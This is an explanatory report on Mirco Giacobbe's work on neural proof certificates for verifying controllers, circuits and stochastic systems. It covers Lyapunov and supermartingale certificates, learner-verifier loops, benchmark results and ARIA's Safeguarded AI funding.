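# Mirco Giacobbe on learned proof certificates as a route to guaranteed AI safety

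## Giacobbe's position and how proof differs from testing

Mirco Giacobbe is a computer scientist at the University of Birmingham who works on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system, as modelled, meets a precisely stated requirement in every case the model allows. For AI safety, he proposes that machine learning should produce both a rule for running a system, such as a robot or a power grid, and a proof certificate, a mathematical object that a separate program can use to check that the rule is safe. If the checking program is sound, meaning that it never passes a false property as proved, a faulty certificate will fail the check, so nobody has to trust the learning algorithm.

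Giacobbe received his doctorate from the Institute of Science and Technology Austria in 2019, according to the University of Birmingham's *Dr Mirco Giacobbe PhD*. He is now an associate professor at Birmingham. His profile on the charitable funding platform Manifund, *Mirco Giacobbe*, also lists him as chief executive of Zeroth Research, a new non-profit in the city. On his own page, *Mirco Giacobbe*, he gives his aim as guaranteeing "that algorithmic systems are safe and trustworthy" by combining machine learning with automated reasoning, the branch of AI in which programs draw conclusions by logical rules. Nearly all the papers he lists there are joint work, many with Alessandro Abate of Oxford. They deal with control systems and software, and his claims about safety concern such systems and hardware, not how to give a chatbot good values.

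### The basic terms

A pole stands upright on a hinge fixed to a cart, and a motor can push the cart left or right along a short track. If the motor does nothing, the pole falls over. The *state* at any moment consists of four numbers: the cart's position, its speed, the pole's angle and how fast that angle is changing.

The *controller* is the rule that picks an action in each state. Here, the action is a force for the motor. A controller learned through reinforcement learning (trial and error against a numerical score) is usually called a *policy*.

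The *system model* is the mathematical description of the controlled system and its environment, not an AI model. For the cart, it consists of equations from mechanics, *s′ = f(s, u)*, that use the current state *s* and the motor force *u* to calculate the state *s′* a fiftieth of a second later. The function *f* includes the masses of the cart and pole, the length of the pole, and perhaps friction. To account for draughts, an engineer can add a disturbance that takes any value up to some limit.

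The *specification* is the requirement, written in mathematics or logic. "The cart should balance the pole" is too vague to prove. A usable version would be "From every starting state where the pole leans less than 3 degrees and the cart and pole are almost still, the pole never leans more than 12 degrees and the cart never reaches the end of the track."

Formal verification of the cart means proving that sentence about the equations and the controller together. Simulation cannot do this, because there are infinitely many starting states and the claim covers unlimited time. A certificate can. In its simplest form, it divides all states into green and red so that every permitted starting state is green, every state with a fallen pole is red, and one step of the equations from any green state leads to a green state. If the division has these properties, the pole never falls, and the proof only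 has to consider one step at a time.

### The argument for learning the proof

Giacobbe's case has five premises, drawn from the abstract of a talk he gave in Oxford in March 2025, the project description for a grant to Zeroth Research, and Zeroth Research's home page (a third-party site keeps a copy).

1. Tests show how a system behaves only in the cases someone has tried. Zeroth Research makes this point in *Making Intelligent Systems Safe, with Mathematical Certainty*, its home page: ordinary evaluation shows that systems "work in known cases" and does not reason about every possible scenario.
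2. A proof covers every case the system model allows. This too comes from the home page, where Zeroth Research offers proof as giving "confidence much beyond what testing alone can offer".
3. Searching for proofs by symbolic reasoning alone scales badly. Zeroth Research calls automated reasoning "mathematically trustworthy but traditionally not as scalable" as learning. The project description, Manifund's *Developing the software infrastructure to make AI systems safe, with formal guarantees*, gives the curse of dimensionality as the team's biggest challenge.
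4. Learning can find candidate proofs. Giacobbe (2025), in *Neural certificates*, the Oxford abstract, describes training a neural network on synthetic runs of the system until the network can serve as the certificate.
5. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Giacobbe states this in the same abstract, as the observation on which the whole method builds.

Giacobbe therefore divides the work between learning, which searches for a proof certificate, and a solver, which checks it. A solver is a program that decides whether any state violates a given condition and returns such a state if there is one. Any violating state it returns becomes new training data, and the search continues.

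Few people would dispute the first premise, and the second is true by definition, so the argument depends mainly on the other three. Finding a certificate is harder than checking one, just as finding the factors of 8,051 takes some work but confirming that 83 times 97 makes 8,051 takes a moment. For the cart, finding a certificate means searching the possible ways of dividing up a four-dimensional space, while checking one means determining whether a single step can lead from any green state to red.

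Checking a certificate can be "much easier than finding" one and still be too hard. The solver has to rule out a violation at every state, and the number of states grows very fast with the number of variables. At a hundred values per variable, the cart has a hundred million combinations, and a machine with twelve variables has 10²⁴. Good solvers do not go through states one at a time, but the growth still hurts their performance. The Manifund description acknowledges this difficulty, presenting the published results as preliminary and promising to "test these new technical hypotheses at scale".

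In October 2026 Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) complicated the premise about scaling. It reported that the language model Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, work that used to take experts years. The result partly supports Giacobbe's proposal, which also uses a formal check to decide whether to accept what an untrusted learner finds. But Claude wrote proofs, whereas in Giacobbe's method the trained network itself is the certificate. He separately claims that neural networks are "an appropriate representation" for certificates, and for ordinary software, written proofs are now a strong alternative. They compete less where a neural network controls a physical process, because a closed-form proof may be unattainable there.

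### Zeroth Research's workflow

Zeroth Research turns the argument into a three-part workflow. In *mathematical modelling*, engineers write a model of the system's environment and the specification in a form that other people can audit. In *formal certification*, a learning algorithm produces a policy and a machine-checkable certificate that the policy meets the specification. In *continual monitoring*, which begins after deployment, software checks whether the system still complies and whether the model's assumptions still hold. On the cart, a monitor could compare each movement with what the equations permit. If the cart moves in a way they rule out, the proof no longer applies to it, and the system should switch to a fallback such as cutting the motor.

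Zeroth Research offers absolute guarantees where total assurance "is not negotiable", and probabilistic ones where an operator can tolerate failures within an agreed margin. The choice often depends on the environment. If draughts never exceed a known strength, it may be possible to prove that the pole never falls. If a very strong gust is unlikely but possible, no controller can be guaranteed to keep the pole up, but it may be possible to prove, for example, that the chance of a fall within an hour is at most one in ten thousand. Certificates for such random systems need different mathematics.

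Zeroth Research also separates two sources of danger. *Modelling risks* come from wrong or overly strict assumptions about the world. For example, the pole may be heavier than the equations assume, or the track may not be level. *Alignment risks* come from a gap between what the system does and what its designer, user or regulator intended. "Alignment" has a wider meaning here than in debates about language models, and it applies to the cart too. A controller could keep the pole within 12 degrees by shaking the cart violently, which would satisfy the specification but not the designer's intent.

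A certificate closes the gap between a system's behaviour and its written specification, but only within the model. It doesn't address errors in the model or a mismatch between the specification and what people meant by it. Zeroth Research relies on the auditable models and monitoring to handle those problems, so its workflow requires much more than a proof.

### What testing can establish

Suppose an engineer runs the cart 3,000 times from randomly chosen starting states and the pole never falls. If the runs are independent and each has a probability *p* of failure, the chance of no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.001. The engineer can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

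This is a real result, and it needs no equations of motion, but the bound shrinks slowly. After *n* runs without a failure it is roughly 3/*n*, so getting it down to one in a million takes about three million such runs. That would be tedious for a cart in a laboratory and may be infeasible for an aircraft or a power grid.

The bound also holds only if deployment resembles the trials. Say the controller fails from one starting state in ten thousand. A batch of 3,000 random runs will miss the problem about 74% of the time. For many uses a flaw that rare would not matter, but it matters a great deal if users tend to bump the cart into just those states, or if someone is deliberately looking for them. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, is interested in proof because of a similar worry. Its *Mathematics for Safe AI* argues that future AI systems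 may anticipate and exploit situations beyond human experience, which would make empirical testing "insufficiently reliable for certification". A proof does not depend on how often a state comes up. If even one bad starting state exists within the model, there is no valid certificate, and a sound solver will not accept any candidate.

So far the comparison favours proof, but it has assumed that the equations are right. A real cart has a motor that responds a little late, a cable that drags and perhaps a sticky patch on the track. A test on the physical cart includes all of these effects, whether or not anyone thought of them, while a proof covers only those in the model. Tests in a simulator lose this advantage because they share the model's mistakes, and they still cover only the cases tried. The critical essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* raises the same problem for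 drones and bridges, arguing that their failure probabilities are estimates, never guarantees, and in practice tend to come from studies of past results rather than from modelling in advance.

Researchers who favour guarantees mostly accept this. RESI's *Institute for Responsible Superintelligence*, the home page of a non-profit that wants safety designed in from the start, describes testing as "crucial for finding failures" but denies that it can show whole classes of problem to be absent. Zeroth Research's own slogan is that empirical evidence "isn't enough", which still leaves it a large role. A proof changes what the engineer tests. Instead of testing whether the pole falls, the engineer tests whether the equations describe the cart, and can do much of that piece by piece, by weighing the pole or timing the motor. This is plainly an easier question for a cart, but it may well not be for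 a hospital or a city.

### Guaranteed safe AI and ARIA's programme

Giacobbe's work belongs to a wider family of proposals, which Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) named in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They defined it by three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world outside it; a safety specification, which describes which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which provides a proof certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the model. The cart example has the same structure, with "system model" in place of "world model". But Dalrymple and colleagues are much more ambitious, because they have in mind AI systems with a high degree of autonomy and general intelligence.

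Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go further in *Provably safe systems*, arguing that building machines to provably satisfy human requirements is the only path that guarantees safe and controlled artificial general intelligence. Giacobbe's stated targets are more modest, and the Manifund description lists them as supply chains, power grids, autonomous robotics and avionics. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, welcomes formally verified software but objects to treating it as a substitute for work on AI safety. That objection applies more strongly to Tegmark and Omohundro than to someone certifying controllers.

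ARIA provides most of the public funding for Giacobbe's agenda, mainly through Safeguarded AI. This £59 million programme began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, lead author of the guaranteed safe AI paper. The University of Birmingham research portal lists Giacobbe on four ARIA-funded projects.

| Project | Giacobbe's role | Part of ARIA's funding | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermartingale Certificates for Temporal Logic | Principal investigator | Safeguarded AI, theory | September 2024 to September 2026 |
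| Safeguarded AI TA3: AstraZeneca + Birmingham | Co-investigator | Safeguarded AI, applications | January 2025 to April 2026 |
| Privacy-preserving AI Safety Verification | Co-investigator | Safeguarded AI, sociotechnical integration | April 2025 to September 2026 |
| Hardware-Level AI Safety Verification | Principal investigator | Separate small grant ("opportunity seed") | September 2025 to February 2027 |

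Zeroth Research reports its own Safeguarded AI grant from ARIA for software infrastructure and human-AI interaction, and the Manifund description lists £1,168,007 from the agency. A further $128,000 through Manifund helps cover salaries because ARIA pays its grants in arrears.

The programme has changed considerably since these projects began. It originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents, and to set aside £18 million for the machine learning this required. ARIA dropped the machine-learning part, and Dalrymple gave the reasons in November 2025 in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). General-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected, and he now thought many of the needed abilities would arrive without ARIA's help. ARIA moved the money to the mathematical toolkit and widened its scope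 to include software and hardware verification. It then shifted its applications work towards cybersecurity and, as ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* records, cancelled a planned second funding round for cyber-physical applications, in which software runs a physical process. It has since put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects.

The cancelled round was the obvious place for Giacobbe to try a certified controller on a working plant. But ARIA did not change the toolkit contracts, and his research on software and hardware suits the new priorities.

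Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, set out the revised plan in May 2026. In the new programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann judges timely international agreement on a gatekeeper scheme less likely than before, which is partly why the gatekeeper is no longer central to the plan. Neural certificates do have a clear place in it. Ammann calls them "a promising alternative approach" for systems such as a neural network controlling a power grid, where a closed-form proof may be intractable. The reason given, as in the Oxford abstract, is that checking a certificate takes far less work than finding one. This is a funder's forecast about work it already pays for, though the thesis does cite published results. Its reading list includes two papers that Giacobbe co-wrote: *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, with Abate, Daniele Ahmed and Andrea Peruffo, and *Neural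 Model Checking*, with Daniel Kroening, Abhinandan Pal and Michael Tautschnig.

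## How a neural network can serve as a checked proof

A neural certificate is a trained network that takes a state of the system and outputs a single number. It proves a claim about the system only if its output obeys certain rules at every state, and the rules depend on the claim. Engineers use a Lyapunov function to show that a system settles at a target and a barrier certificate to show that it never enters a dangerous region.

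### Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates

A marble rolling in a bowl loses energy to friction until it comes to rest at the bottom. A Lyapunov function, *V*, gives each state an energy-like number that behaves in the same way. Suppose a system moves from state *x* to state *f(x)* in one step, and the target is the state 0. Then *V* must satisfy two conditions:

- *V*(0) = 0, and *V(x)* > 0 at every other state.
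- *V(f(x))* < *V(x)* at every state except 0.

If the system moves continuously, *f(x)* gives its direction and speed instead of its next state. The second condition then becomes ∇*V(x)* · *f(x)* < 0, which means *V* decreases as the system moves.

Both conditions concern a single moment, but together they determine what happens in the long run. The second holds at every state, so *V* keeps falling for as long as the system runs. If *V* and *f* are continuous, and the states where *V* is no higher than at the start form a bounded region, then *V* cannot level off above zero. Suppose it stayed above some level *m* > 0. The one-step drop at the states in that region with *V* ≥ *m* has a smallest value *d* > 0, so *V* would lose at least *d* at every step and sink below *m* after finitely many steps, a contradiction. Therefore *V* goes to zero and the state goes to the target.

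A barrier certificate is a function *B* that separates the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023), in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models*, define it for continuous systems with three conditions: *B* is at most zero at every starting state, above zero at every unsafe state, and falling as the system moves through any state where *B* equals zero. The system can't become unsafe because *B* would have to rise through zero, where it is always falling. A system that moves in steps could jump past *B* = 0, so the last condition becomes "if *B(x)* ≤ 0, then *B(f(x))* ≤ 0". The green states in the cart example are those with *B(x)* ≤ 0.

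### The learner-verifier loop

No general method constructs Lyapunov functions automatically for nonlinear systems, and constructing them by hand takes expertise. *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (Abate, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) constructs them with a loop between a learner, which trains a network to act as *V*, and a solver, which acts as the verifier. The paper treats systems whose controller, if any, is already fixed. The network's neurons square their inputs and have no constant terms, so *V*(0) = 0 holds automatically.

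1. The program draws random states from a chosen region, such as a circle around the target.
2. The learner adjusts the network's weights by gradient descent to reduce a loss at those states. With *V̇* for the rate at which *V* changes along the motion, the loss at a state *s* is LR(*V̇(s)* + ε) + LR(−*V(s)* + ε). Here ε is a margin of 0.01, and LR(*p*) equals *p* when *p* is positive and a small multiple of *p* otherwise. A state that breaks a condition therefore adds a penalty, and a state that meets both conditions with room to spare earns a small reward.
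3. The solver treats the weights as constants and the state as the unknown. It determines whether any *x* in the region, other than the target, has *V̇(x)* ≥ 0 or *V(x)* ≤ 0.
4. If one exists, the solver returns it as a counterexample. The program adds it to the samples, along with 20 random states from nearby, because a learner that gets one new point at a time tends to fit just that point.
5. The learner retrains on the larger set and the solver checks again. The loop stops when the solver proves that no counterexample exists.

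Abate and colleagues demonstrated this on the system *ẋ* = −*x* + *xy*, *ẏ* = −*y*, using a circle of radius 100 and a network with two hidden neurons. The solver rejected the first two candidates, each time returning a point where *V* did not decrease, and proved the third correct.

The proof guarantees convergence from only part of the circle, because a state can leave the circle while *V* is falling. At the point (50, 50), *x* grows at 2,450 per unit of time, so the state almost immediately leaves the circle and enters an area where nobody has checked the conditions. As Edwards and colleagues explain, a Lyapunov function on a region shows only that the system converges from some part of that region. Convergence is guaranteed from a set of the form *V(x)* ≤ β that lies wholly inside the region, because *V* would have to rise for the state to leave that set.

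For this system the difference is large. The function *V* = 0.0003*x*² + *y*² has the same form as the network and meets both conditions on the whole circle. But the largest set *V* ≤ β that fits inside the circle is an ellipse that reaches 100 along the *x*-axis and only about 1.7 along the *y*-axis, so it covers less than 2% of the circle's area. An engineer who needs convergence from particular starting states has to prove separately that those states lie inside such a set.

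### An example with two weights

The whole loop can be followed by hand on a very small system, *x*(*t*+1) = −0.5·*x*(*t*). Each step halves the distance to zero and flips the sign, so a run might go 8, −4, 2, −1. As the candidate, take a network with two neurons:

*V(x)* = *a*·max(*x*, 0) + *b*·max(−*x*, 0)

This is a V-shaped graph with slope *a* to the right of zero and slope *b* to the left. Training has to set *a* and *b*.

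Suppose the random samples all happen to be positive, and training settles on *a* = 3 and *b* = 1. At *x* = 2, *V* is 6. The next state is −1, where *V* is 1. *V* also decreases from every other positive state, so the candidate passes on every sample, however many there are.

The solver, which is not limited to the samples, returns *x* = −1. *V* is 1 there but rises to 1.5 at the next state, 0.5. The program adds −1 to the samples, and the learner now finds *a* = *b* = 1. This makes *V(x)* the distance from zero, which halves at every step, and the solver proves that both conditions hold for every nonzero *x*.

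Which weights would have worked? For positive *x*, *V* goes from *ax* to *bx*/2, so it falls exactly when *a*/*b* > 1/2. For negative *x*, it goes from *b*|*x*| to *a*|*x*|/2, so it falls exactly when *a*/*b* < 2. With both weights positive, the candidate is a valid certificate if and only if

1/2 < *a*/*b* < 2.

The first attempt, with a ratio of 3, failed even though the system converges from every starting point. A counterexample therefore shows that the candidate is wrong, but doesn't necessarily mean the system is faulty. One counterexample was enough here because *V* is a straight line on each side of zero, so −1 can stand for all negative states. In a larger network, a repair in one place can cause a violation somewhere else.

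The finished *V* can also serve as a barrier. Suppose the system starts within 1 of zero and the unsafe states are more than 2 from zero. Then *B(x)* = *V(x)* − 1.5 meets all the conditions, because a state within 1.5 of zero moves to one within 0.75.

### Why only the solver needs to be sound

Zero loss on the samples shows only that the network satisfies the conditions at those states. The solver provides the proof by establishing that no state violates them, so even a learner that guessed at random could waste time but not lead to a false proof.

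Abate and colleagues used the solver Z3, whose method for polynomials is complete as well as sound, so its counterexamples are always real violations. Some solvers for other kinds of function can return spurious counterexamples, which may add extra rounds but can't produce a false proof. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes a variant that drops the solver for the sake of scale and draws statistical conclusions from the training samples. The resulting certificate is probably approximately correct, which is a weaker guarantee.

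Anyone relying on the proof still has to trust the solver, which is a complicated program, and the translation of the system into the solver's language. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) acknowledges a similar gap in Vehicle, a tool that passes results about neural networks to theorem provers. The provers do not recheck those results, so users have to trust both Vehicle and the solvers behind it.

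The loop may also never end. Abate and colleagues could not guarantee that it would, so they stopped it after 100 rounds and gave the solver at most 30 seconds. A loop stopped this way has not shown whether the system meets the specification. The system may violate it, in which case no certificate exists. It is also possible that a certificate exists but the network is too small to represent it, training keeps missing it, or the solver is too slow.

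Their own results show that a timeout reveals little about whether a system is stable. They ran the demonstration system again on a circle of radius 500 with eleven different networks. A single layer of 50 neurons produced a proof in 12 seconds, while a single layer of two neurons and all five two-layer networks ran out of time, even though the system was equally stable in every run. Edwards and colleagues note that their kind of barrier certificate exists for any safe system, but a given network may not be able to represent it, and training may not find it.

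### Is checking really easier than finding?

The 2020 experiments are a small first test of Giacobbe's premise that checking a certificate is easier than finding one. On four systems with two or three variables, Abate and colleagues found certificates in at most 34 seconds, for regions of radius 100 to 1,000. Two rival methods, one of them also neural, timed out beyond a radius of 1. But on the slowest of the four systems, the solver's checks took 33.1 of the 33.3 seconds, far longer than learning the candidate.

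In much larger tests, *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) verified digital circuit designs written in SystemVerilog, a language that chip engineers use. The only neural network involved was the certificate, not part of the designs, so these experiments do not show that neural controllers can be verified.

The specifications required something to keep happening, for instance that a controller keeps switching a display back on. Engineers call this *liveness*, whereas *safety* requires that something never happens. The certificate for liveness is a *ranking function*, which is closely related to the Lyapunov function. The method runs the circuit alongside a small monitor that passes through a marked state infinitely often if and only if the run violates the specification. The ranking function must never rise, and it must drop every time the monitor is in a marked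 state. Its values are whole numbers with a lowest value, so it can drop only finitely many times, and therefore no run can violate the specification.

One of their examples is a buffer that fills up to seven packets, empties, and fills again. The network learned a countdown to prove that the buffer always becomes full again. The countdown is at 14 one clock cycle after the buffer was full, and it decreases by one per cycle until it reaches 1, when the buffer is full again. If the buffer never refilled, the countdown would fall below its lowest value.

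The 2024 experiment covered ten designs, including controllers for LCD and VGA displays, a serial transmitter and several counters. Giacobbe and colleagues varied the designs' sizes to create 194 tasks and gave each tool five hours per task. They compared the neural method with two academic tools, nuXmv and ABC, and two commercial ones that the paper calls X and Y. The neural method solved 180 tasks, and X, the best of the other tools, solved 156. Ten of the neural method's 14 failures were on the VGA controller, where training got stuck every time. The method was also slow on easy problems, taking up to half an hour on serial transmitter tasks that nuXmv, ABC and X each finished within a few seconds.

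A year later, *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant*, by Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, extended the method to safety. The states to which the new network assigns a value of at most a learned threshold κ form a set that the system cannot leave, just like the states with *B* ≤ 0, and inside that set the value also works as a ranking function. The paper also replaced gradient descent with a constraint solver, which either finds weights that fit every sample exactly or reports that there are none, in which case the program enlarges the network. In 2024, heavy random sampling had made the loop almost unnecessary, and only four tasks needed a counterexample. The 2025 version starts with no samples and learns only from counterexamples.

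This evaluation used eleven designs and 634 tasks, again with five hours for each. The comparison tools were nuXmv, ABC and rIC3, a newer academic tool, plus the 2024 neural method for liveness.

| Tasks solved | 2024: liveness (194) | 2025: liveness (219) | 2025: safety (206) | 2025: both combined (209) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural method, 2025 | – | 192 | 190 | 172 |
| Neural method, 2024 | 180 | 172 | – | – |
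| nuXmv | 117 | 180 | 206 | 154 |
| ABC | 57 | 78 | 206 | 96 |
| rIC3 | – | 110 | 196 | 129 |
| Commercial tool X | 156 | – | – | – |
| Commercial tool Y | 0 | – | – | – |

The neural method came last on pure safety tasks, where the older tools have had decades of tuning, and first on the other two kinds. Across all 634 tasks it narrowly led nuXmv, solving 554 to nuXmv's 540. On the original 194 liveness tasks, the lead over nuXmv shrank between the two papers. In 2024 the neural method solved 180 of them and nuXmv solved 117. When Giacobbe and colleagues reran both in 2025, each solved 172, and the new neural method solved 178. The rerun used a newer version of nuXmv and a computer with twice the memory, and either may explain the change.

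The speed advantage is much clearer. The 2025 method was at least ten times faster than the best rival on 46% of liveness tasks. It was at least a hundred times faster on 43% of the combined tasks, and every other tool ran out of time on 18% of them. But Giacobbe and colleagues describe the designs as textbook-level and say the results may not carry over to other workloads.

The evidence is mixed on the premise that checking a proof is easier than finding one. If "finding" means training, the 2024 timings go against the premise, because training was faster than checking on 97% of tasks and at least ten times faster on 46%. On one counter task that no rival solved, training took 36 seconds out of a total of nearly two and a half hours. But most of the failures came from finding. This was true of the VGA tasks in 2024 and of nearly all 80 failures in 2025, where only two were timeouts and the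 learning step usually crashed, found no suitable weights or made numerical errors.

The comparison with tools that search for the whole proof symbolically matters more for Giacobbe's argument. Learning a candidate proof and then checking it was usually faster than using these tools for liveness properties, even including the time spent on the check, but usually not for pure safety properties.

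## Guarantees for random systems and reinforcement-learning policies

Many of the systems that Giacobbe hopes to certify involve both neural networks and randomness, while the circuits in the previous section had neither. Training, rather than a person, sets the thousands of weights in a policy, and a gust of wind or a noisy sensor can make the same state lead to different next states.

### Checking a policy after training

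Reinforcement learning usually trains a policy in episodes of limited length, so a good score shows only that the policy works for that long. In *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021) presented the first method for proving that a neural network keeps a system safe for unlimited time. This early method takes a trained policy and calculates a set that contains every state the system can reach, rather than training a certificate.

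1. The program starts with the set of permitted starting states, X₀.
2. From each set Xₜ, it calculates a set Xₜ₊₁ that contains every state the system could be in one step later, for any disturbance within fixed limits. The new set is usually somewhat too large, because the exact one would be too complicated to store.
3. If the new set overlaps the unsafe states, the program stops without an answer. The policy may be unsafe, or the overlap may consist of extra states that the system never reaches.
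4. If the new set lies wholly inside the earlier ones, further steps lead nowhere new. The sets together then form a green region like the one in the cart example, and the policy is safe for ever.

Each set is a union of polyhedra, shapes with flat sides, and the user chooses which directions the sides can face. In one test, a neural network controls a car that follows another car moving at a constant speed, and the cars crash if the gap between them reaches zero. Rectangles bound each car's position separately but not the gap, so they soon overlap the crash states. Octagons bound the gap, but they also bound the distance travelled, which grows for ever, so step 4 never succeeds. Bacci and colleagues got the proof to work by designing a shape that bounds the gap but not the distance travelled.

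They tested networks with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons and allowed 300 seconds for each proof. The times below are averages over the successful proofs.

| System | Variables | Policies proved safe | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball (rectangles) | 2 | 11 of 11 | 40 s |
| Cruise control, exact sensors | 6 | 20 of 22 | 171 s |
| Cruise control, sensor error up to 0.05 | 6 | 5 of 22 | 124 s |
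| Cart and pole, 1,000 steps per second | 4 | 4 of 6 | 67 s |
| Cart and pole, 50 steps per second | 4 | 3 of 6 | 174 s |

Bacci and colleagues interpret the drop from 20 policies to 5 as a loss of safety, but their method can't distinguish an unsafe policy from a safe one whose safety it failed to prove. The cart result is also weaker than the specification used earlier in this report. Their polyhedra don't include the cart's position, so the proof shows that the pole stays up but not that the cart stays on its track.

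*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes overly large sets as the main challenge for methods of this kind. It adds that the usual remedy, splitting the states into smaller regions, can require exponentially many checks.

### Certificates that fall on average

The method above works only when disturbances have fixed limits. If a rare gust could knock the pole over, the guarantee has to be probabilistic.

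A supermartingale certificate is a function *W* that gives every state a number of at least zero and does not rise on average from one step to the next:

E[*W*(next state) | current state *s*] ≤ *W*(*s*).

*W* may still rise on a particular step. The term comes from probability theory, where the standard example is the wealth of a gambler whose bets are fair or unfavourable. Two short arguments derive a guarantee from such a function.

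Suppose *W* falls by at least ε on average at every state outside a target. Every step the system takes before arriving then uses up at least ε of the expected value of *W*. The expected value starts at *W*(start) and cannot drop below zero, so the expected number of such steps is at most *W*(start)/ε:

E[time to reach the target] ≤ *W*(start)/ε.

Because this is finite, the system reaches the target with probability 1.

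For safety, suppose *W* never rises on average, is at least 1 at every unsafe state, and starts at 0.01. If we freeze the system as soon as it becomes unsafe, the expected value of *W* still never rises, so it is at most 0.01 after any number of steps. Let *p* be the probability that the system has frozen by then. The frozen runs contribute at least *p* × 1 to the expected value, and the other runs contribute at least zero, so *p* ≤ 0.01. This holds however long the system runs, so the chance that it ever becomes unsafe is at most 1%.

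*Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025) combines the two arguments in an example about a gambler who starts with $10. Each bet wins $1 with probability 0.51 and loses $1 with probability 0.49, and the gambler stops at zero. The probability of ruin can be bounded from below using a cut-off such as $50. The function 50 − *x*, where *x* is the gambler's wealth, falls by 0.02 per bet on average, so the gambler reaches $0 or $50 after at most 40/0.02 = 2,000 bets on average. Another function equals 1 at $50, never rises on average and starts at about 0.38, so the chance of reaching $50 is at most 38%. The chance of ruin is therefore at least 62%. The exact chance is 67%, and raising the cut-off brings the bound as close to it as desired. The bound on time is much looser, since the exact average is about 450 bets.

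A guarantee for unlimited time is sometimes impossible. If every hour brings the same small chance of a gust that no controller can resist, the pole will eventually fall with probability 1. A version of the safety argument can still limit the risk over a fixed period. If *W* rises by at most *c* per step on average, the chance of becoming unsafe within *n* steps is at most *W*(start) + *cn*. The cart takes 180,000 steps in an hour, so if *W* starts at 0.00001 and rises by at most 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per step on average, the chance of a fall within the hour is at most one in ten thousand.

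### Continuous time

All these arguments apply to systems that change in steps, but a real pendulum moves continuously. In *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2024) trained the first neural certificates with formal guarantees for systems in which random noise acts at every instant. The paper appeared in the AI alignment track of the 2025 AAAI conference, although it is about control systems. The certificate uses the average rate of change of *W* instead of the average change over one step. This rate includes a term for the curvature of *W*, because where *W* is curved, the effects of equal pushes in opposite directions don't cancel out.

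The certificate shows that the system reaches a target without first becoming unsafe, and then stays there. If *W* is at most α at the start and at least β at every unsafe state, the probability of arriving safely is at least 1 − α/β, by the same reasoning as the 1% bound. A similar pair of levels inside the target bounds the probability of staying. In their experiments, Neustroev and colleagues required 90% for arriving safely and 90% for staying, which guarantees at least 80% for both together.

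They certified two systems, each with two variables. One was a pendulum that a neural policy had to lift from near its hanging position to within 90 degrees of upright. The other was a random process from financial mathematics with a simple policy that pushed it towards zero. They used a version of the learner-verifier loop in which the verifier divides the region into small cells, bounds *W* and its rate of change in each, and subdivides any cell where the bounds are too loose. Training needed about three checks for the pendulum, averaging 15 seconds each on a laptop, and about eleven for the other system, averaging 21 seconds each.

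These times are short, but the pendulum's grid had 400 intervals per variable, or 160,000 cells before any subdivision. At the same resolution, a grid for the four-variable cart would have more than 25 billion cells. The proof also assumes that the system stays within the bounded region the cells cover, and unbounded noise could push it out.

### Requirements over time

Some requirements go beyond reaching, avoiding and staying. For example, a delivery robot might have to visit two depots repeatedly while avoiding a staircase. Engineers write such requirements in *linear temporal logic*, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2024) introduced the first supermartingale certificate for all requirements of this kind.

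As in the circuit experiments, a small monitor runs alongside the system. For "reach *b* and always avoid *h*", it can have three states: searching for *b*, reached *b*, and failed. If the system touches *h*, the monitor enters the failed state and stays there. The system meets the requirement if the monitor spends only finitely many steps in the searching or failed states.

In general, the monitor has a set of states *A* that it may keep visiting forever only if it also keeps visiting a set *B*. The certificate, called a *Streett supermartingale*, must fall by at least ε on average at states in *A* but not *B*. It may rise by a limited amount in *B*, and must not rise on average anywhere else. If the monitor kept visiting *A* after its last visit to *B*, the certificate would eventually have to fall below its lower bound, like the ranking function for the circuits. A convergence theorem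 shows that such runs have probability zero. Some requirements need several pairs of *A* and *B*, each with its own certificate.

The 2024 certificates prove that a system meets its requirement with probability 1. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* added lower and upper bounds on the probability. To get a lower bound of 95%, for example, a program finds a region that the system leaves with probability at most 5% and proves the requirement for runs that stay inside. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) appeared at about the same time, with a certificate that serves the same purpose but uses a different kind of monitor. Both papers describe their result as the first. In all three papers, the program uses a solver to find the coefficients of a formula of a fixed shape, such as a polynomial, instead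 of training a neural network.

Sometimes the search fails because no certificate exists, even though the system meets its requirement. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a casino that lends money without limit. A gambler starts with $1 and bets on a fair coin, but while the gambler is in debt, the coin is biased against them. With probability 1, the gambler eventually stays in debt forever. A Streett supermartingale for this requirement would have to fall by ε at every solvent state, so by the argument about expected time, the average number of solvent steps would be finite. But the average time before the gambler first falls into debt is infinite, so no such certificate exists.

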